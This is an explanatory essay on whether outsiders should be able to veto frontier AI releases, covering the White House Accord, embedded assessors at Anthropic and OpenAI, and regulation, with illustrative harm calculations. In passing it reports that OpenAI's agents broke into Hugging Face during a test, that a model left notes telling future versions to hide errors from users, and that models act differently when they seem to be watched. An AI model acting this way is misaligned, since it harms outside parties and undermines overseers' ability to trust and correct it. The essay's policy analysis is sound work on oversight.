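The bodies that can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic are part of those companies' own governance. A regulator, a testing laboratory or a rival company could hold a key instead. Outsiders already check frontier models, but most can only inspect or report.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, the accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of directors receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

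Each company finds its own auditor. The accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or independence, does not require anyone to publish the results, and does not specify what directors must do about a serious problem, according to an article in the National Law Review. If an auditor found that a model's safeguards did not work, the company would be committed to repairing them, but not to holding the model back until they were repaired.

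According to the article, a company faces no legal consequence for ignoring the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, thinks the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company for breaking such a public promise. That threat would work best against a company that falsely claimed to have been audited. It would be weaker against one that released a model after a bad audit, because the accord includes no promise to delay release.

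### Assessors inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer to providing it. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

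UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators keep permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish its findings.

OpenAI's first assessors have less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether to grant further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment and will report which of its requests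 OpenAI refused.

Transluce's complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce is closer to holding a key than the other assessors are, because its evidence reaches the committee without passing through the chief executive.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Under a condition quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited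 Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which may be a bigger gap for a release decision.

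OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is normal for software flaws, but it means the public may learn of a warning only after the model is on sale.

### Laws, institutes and a planned standards body

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's law requires companies to publish their own safety rules and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but it does not stop the company from releasing its next model.

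The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and, since August 2026, fine providers that do not comply. But providers don't need the Commission's approval to start selling a model, so it doesn't hold a key to release. China comes closer to requiring one. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch, although officials are largely concerned with political and other forbidden content.

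Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the discussions followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can bar brokers from the business because the law requires firms that deal with the public to belong to it. If AI companies could leave their standards body whenever it refused a model, its refusals would not be binding.

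| Outsider | What it can do | Can it refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Assess controls and report to directors | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Inspect, and publish without approval | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter, and publish with approval | No |
| Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI | Inspect within agreed limits, and publish after redactions | No, but Transluce reports to a committee that can |
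| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Audit | No |
| American and British testing institutes | Test by agreement | No |
| European Commission | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall | Not in advance, but it can act after release |
| Chinese regulators | Assess and register public chatbots | Yes, mainly over content |
| Planned standards body | Test before release | Undecided |

### The argument for an outside key

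The argument for giving an outsider the power to refuse has five premises:

1. Signers inside a company share a superior and a commercial interest, so they will approve some releases that they should refuse.
2. An outsider can learn enough about a model to judge it.
3. The rule would bind the company's rivals too.
4. If the keyholders disagree, not releasing the model is safer than releasing it.
5. The errors that the outsider prevents would do more harm than the delays and wrongful refusals she causes.

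**Insiders share an interest.** The bank and Boeing cases show that a second approval can be weaker when both approvers answer to the same superior. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general describing a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on that claim.

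But outsiders can also develop ties to the company. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, who calls seating auditors among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An assessor may also hope for another contract or a takeover. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The premise therefore supports an outside key only if someone other than the company chooses and pays the outsider. Cato prefers to let companies choose, because it thinks government licensing of auditors would create other problems. Drug sponsors had the same freedom when they could look for a lenient ethics board.

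**An outsider can know enough.** In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, and had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

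Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. There may be too few such experts. A model's behavior can also mislead auditors. In August Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be, answering more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

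Insiders face that last problem too, so it is no reason to rely on them alone. The harder problem is that an outsider who spends months in the office learns more but also makes friends there. A company could have embedded assessors gather the evidence and let a keyholder who does not work alongside the staff decide.

The case for an outside key is stronger if rival companies are bound by it too. If only one company needs an outsider's approval, a refusal may send its customers to a rival whose model is just as dangerous. If this happened half the time, a refusal would prevent only half as much harm, so a false approval would have to be twice as bad to justify the key. Cato notes that it is unclear what would happen to a new company that never signed the White House Accord and ignored it. A law covering every model sold in a market, like the European one, reduces this problem, but people can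 still download models from elsewhere.

Not releasing a model is often safer, but there are exceptions. A refusal may block a security fix for the version already on sale. Withholding a model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities also does harm if attackers have something similar, because defenders could have used it to fix them. A company can deal with both problems by letting urgent repairs through quickly and giving vetted defenders early access.

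The third exception is that a company may already be using a model it hasn't released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. According to UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. A key to public release would have come too late to prevent either. A key to internal use might help. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic now makes its researchers wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models, and a second keyholder could examine the model during that time.

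### How harmful would a bad release have to be?

The fifth premise depends on numbers that nobody knows, but the 1,000 proposals can illustrate it. Suppose they are model releases and 100 of them are unsafe. The company has two signers, each of whom would approve 20% of the unsafe releases and 90% of the safe ones. Because they share a superior and a test report, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.8. If both must approve a release, about 17 unsafe releases go ahead and about 106 safe ones are blocked.

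An outside signer who judges as well as the company's signers, but independently, would reduce the number of unsafe releases approved from 17 to about 3 and block another 79 safe releases. If poor access led her to approve 40% of unsafe releases instead of 20%, and 80% of safe ones instead of 90%, she would reduce the 17 to about 7 and block another 159 safe releases rather than 79. The table gives the total harm, counting each blocked safe release as 1.

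| Who must approve | A false approval costs 3 | Costs 10 | Costs 30 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two company signers | 157 | 274 | 610 | 1,786 |
| The same two and a well-informed outsider | 196 | 219 | 286 | 522 |
| The same two and a poorly informed outsider | 285 | 332 | 467 | 937 |

The well-informed outsider is worth having if approving an unsafe release is more than about 6 times as harmful as refusing a safe one. For the poorly informed outsider, the threshold is about 16 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 releases were unsafe, these thresholds would rise to about 65 and 173. Because the threshold depends on how well informed the outsider is, the disputes about interviews and internal messages matter even to people who mainly care about the veto.

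People who expect a bad release to cause some fraud and embarrassment will see little reason for an outside key, while those who think it could help a terrorist start a pandemic will want one even if the person holding it is poorly informed. Their disagreement is largely about how much harm a bad release could do, and there have been too few disasters to settle it.

### Four designs

The simplest design requires one signature from the company and one from outside. Rubio-Licht argues that a company whose model fails a safety evaluation should have to make it safe or not release it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology takes a similar view of voluntary testing and wants companies to be required to fix what testers find. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require embedded evaluators. As Rubio-Licht describes it, the bill would require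 a company to admit evaluators, which is different from requiring their consent to a release. Cato's objection to licensing auditors would presumably apply even more strongly to licensing models. An outside signer can also block a release by being slow, whatever she thinks of the model.

A veto that expires would limit delays. The outsider could refuse at once, but her refusal would lapse after perhaps 30 days unless she gave written reasons that an appeal panel accepted. Suppose the well-informed outsider could justify three-quarters of her correct refusals but only a quarter of her mistaken ones. She would prevent about 10 false approvals instead of 13, and block about 20 additional safe releases instead of 79. The key would be worthwhile if a false approval were at least about twice as bad as a wrongful refusal.

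The weakness is that the company holds most of the evidence she needs to support her reasons. The veto would also tend not to stop hazards that are new or hard to explain. People who fear licensing should find this design easier to accept than a permanent veto. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", so Chiodo would probably reject the design unless the panel could see everything. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered its assessors even this limited veto.

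The European Union has chosen a right to stop a model after release. This does not delay the release, and it lets the outsider learn from what customers experience. It suits a model that runs on the company's own computers, since the company can switch it off, but does little about a model whose weights have been published, because nobody can recall the copies. Cato worries that such powers in the United States have no clear limits. It cites the export controls on Anthropic's models as a possible form of market ban, and asks which agency would decide and on what grounds. A right to stop a model could address part of this concern by allowing a short pause on suspicion and a longer one only with published reasons.

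Under mutual approval, rival companies would hold keys to each other's releases. In September Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release, but he did not propose vetoes. Rivals have the necessary experts and don't report to the same superior, but they gain when a competitor's good product stays off the market. If a rival refused 30% of safe releases instead of 10%, but still caught four-fifths of the unsafe ones, its key would be worthwhile only if approving an unsafe model were about 18 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Companies that depend on each other's consent might also approve everything. A pact between competitors over who may sell what could break competition law.

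Two governments could make a similar arrangement, as Britain and the United States did with the Thor missiles. Those two countries were allies, and each could see whether the other had turned its key. The United States and China would each have reason to block the release of the other's best models, and neither could easily tell what the other was using in secret. Rubio-Licht expects it would be hard to get Chinese companies to cooperate even with safety evaluations. Both governments would give up less by granting a right to inspect than by granting a veto, because neither could block the other's models.
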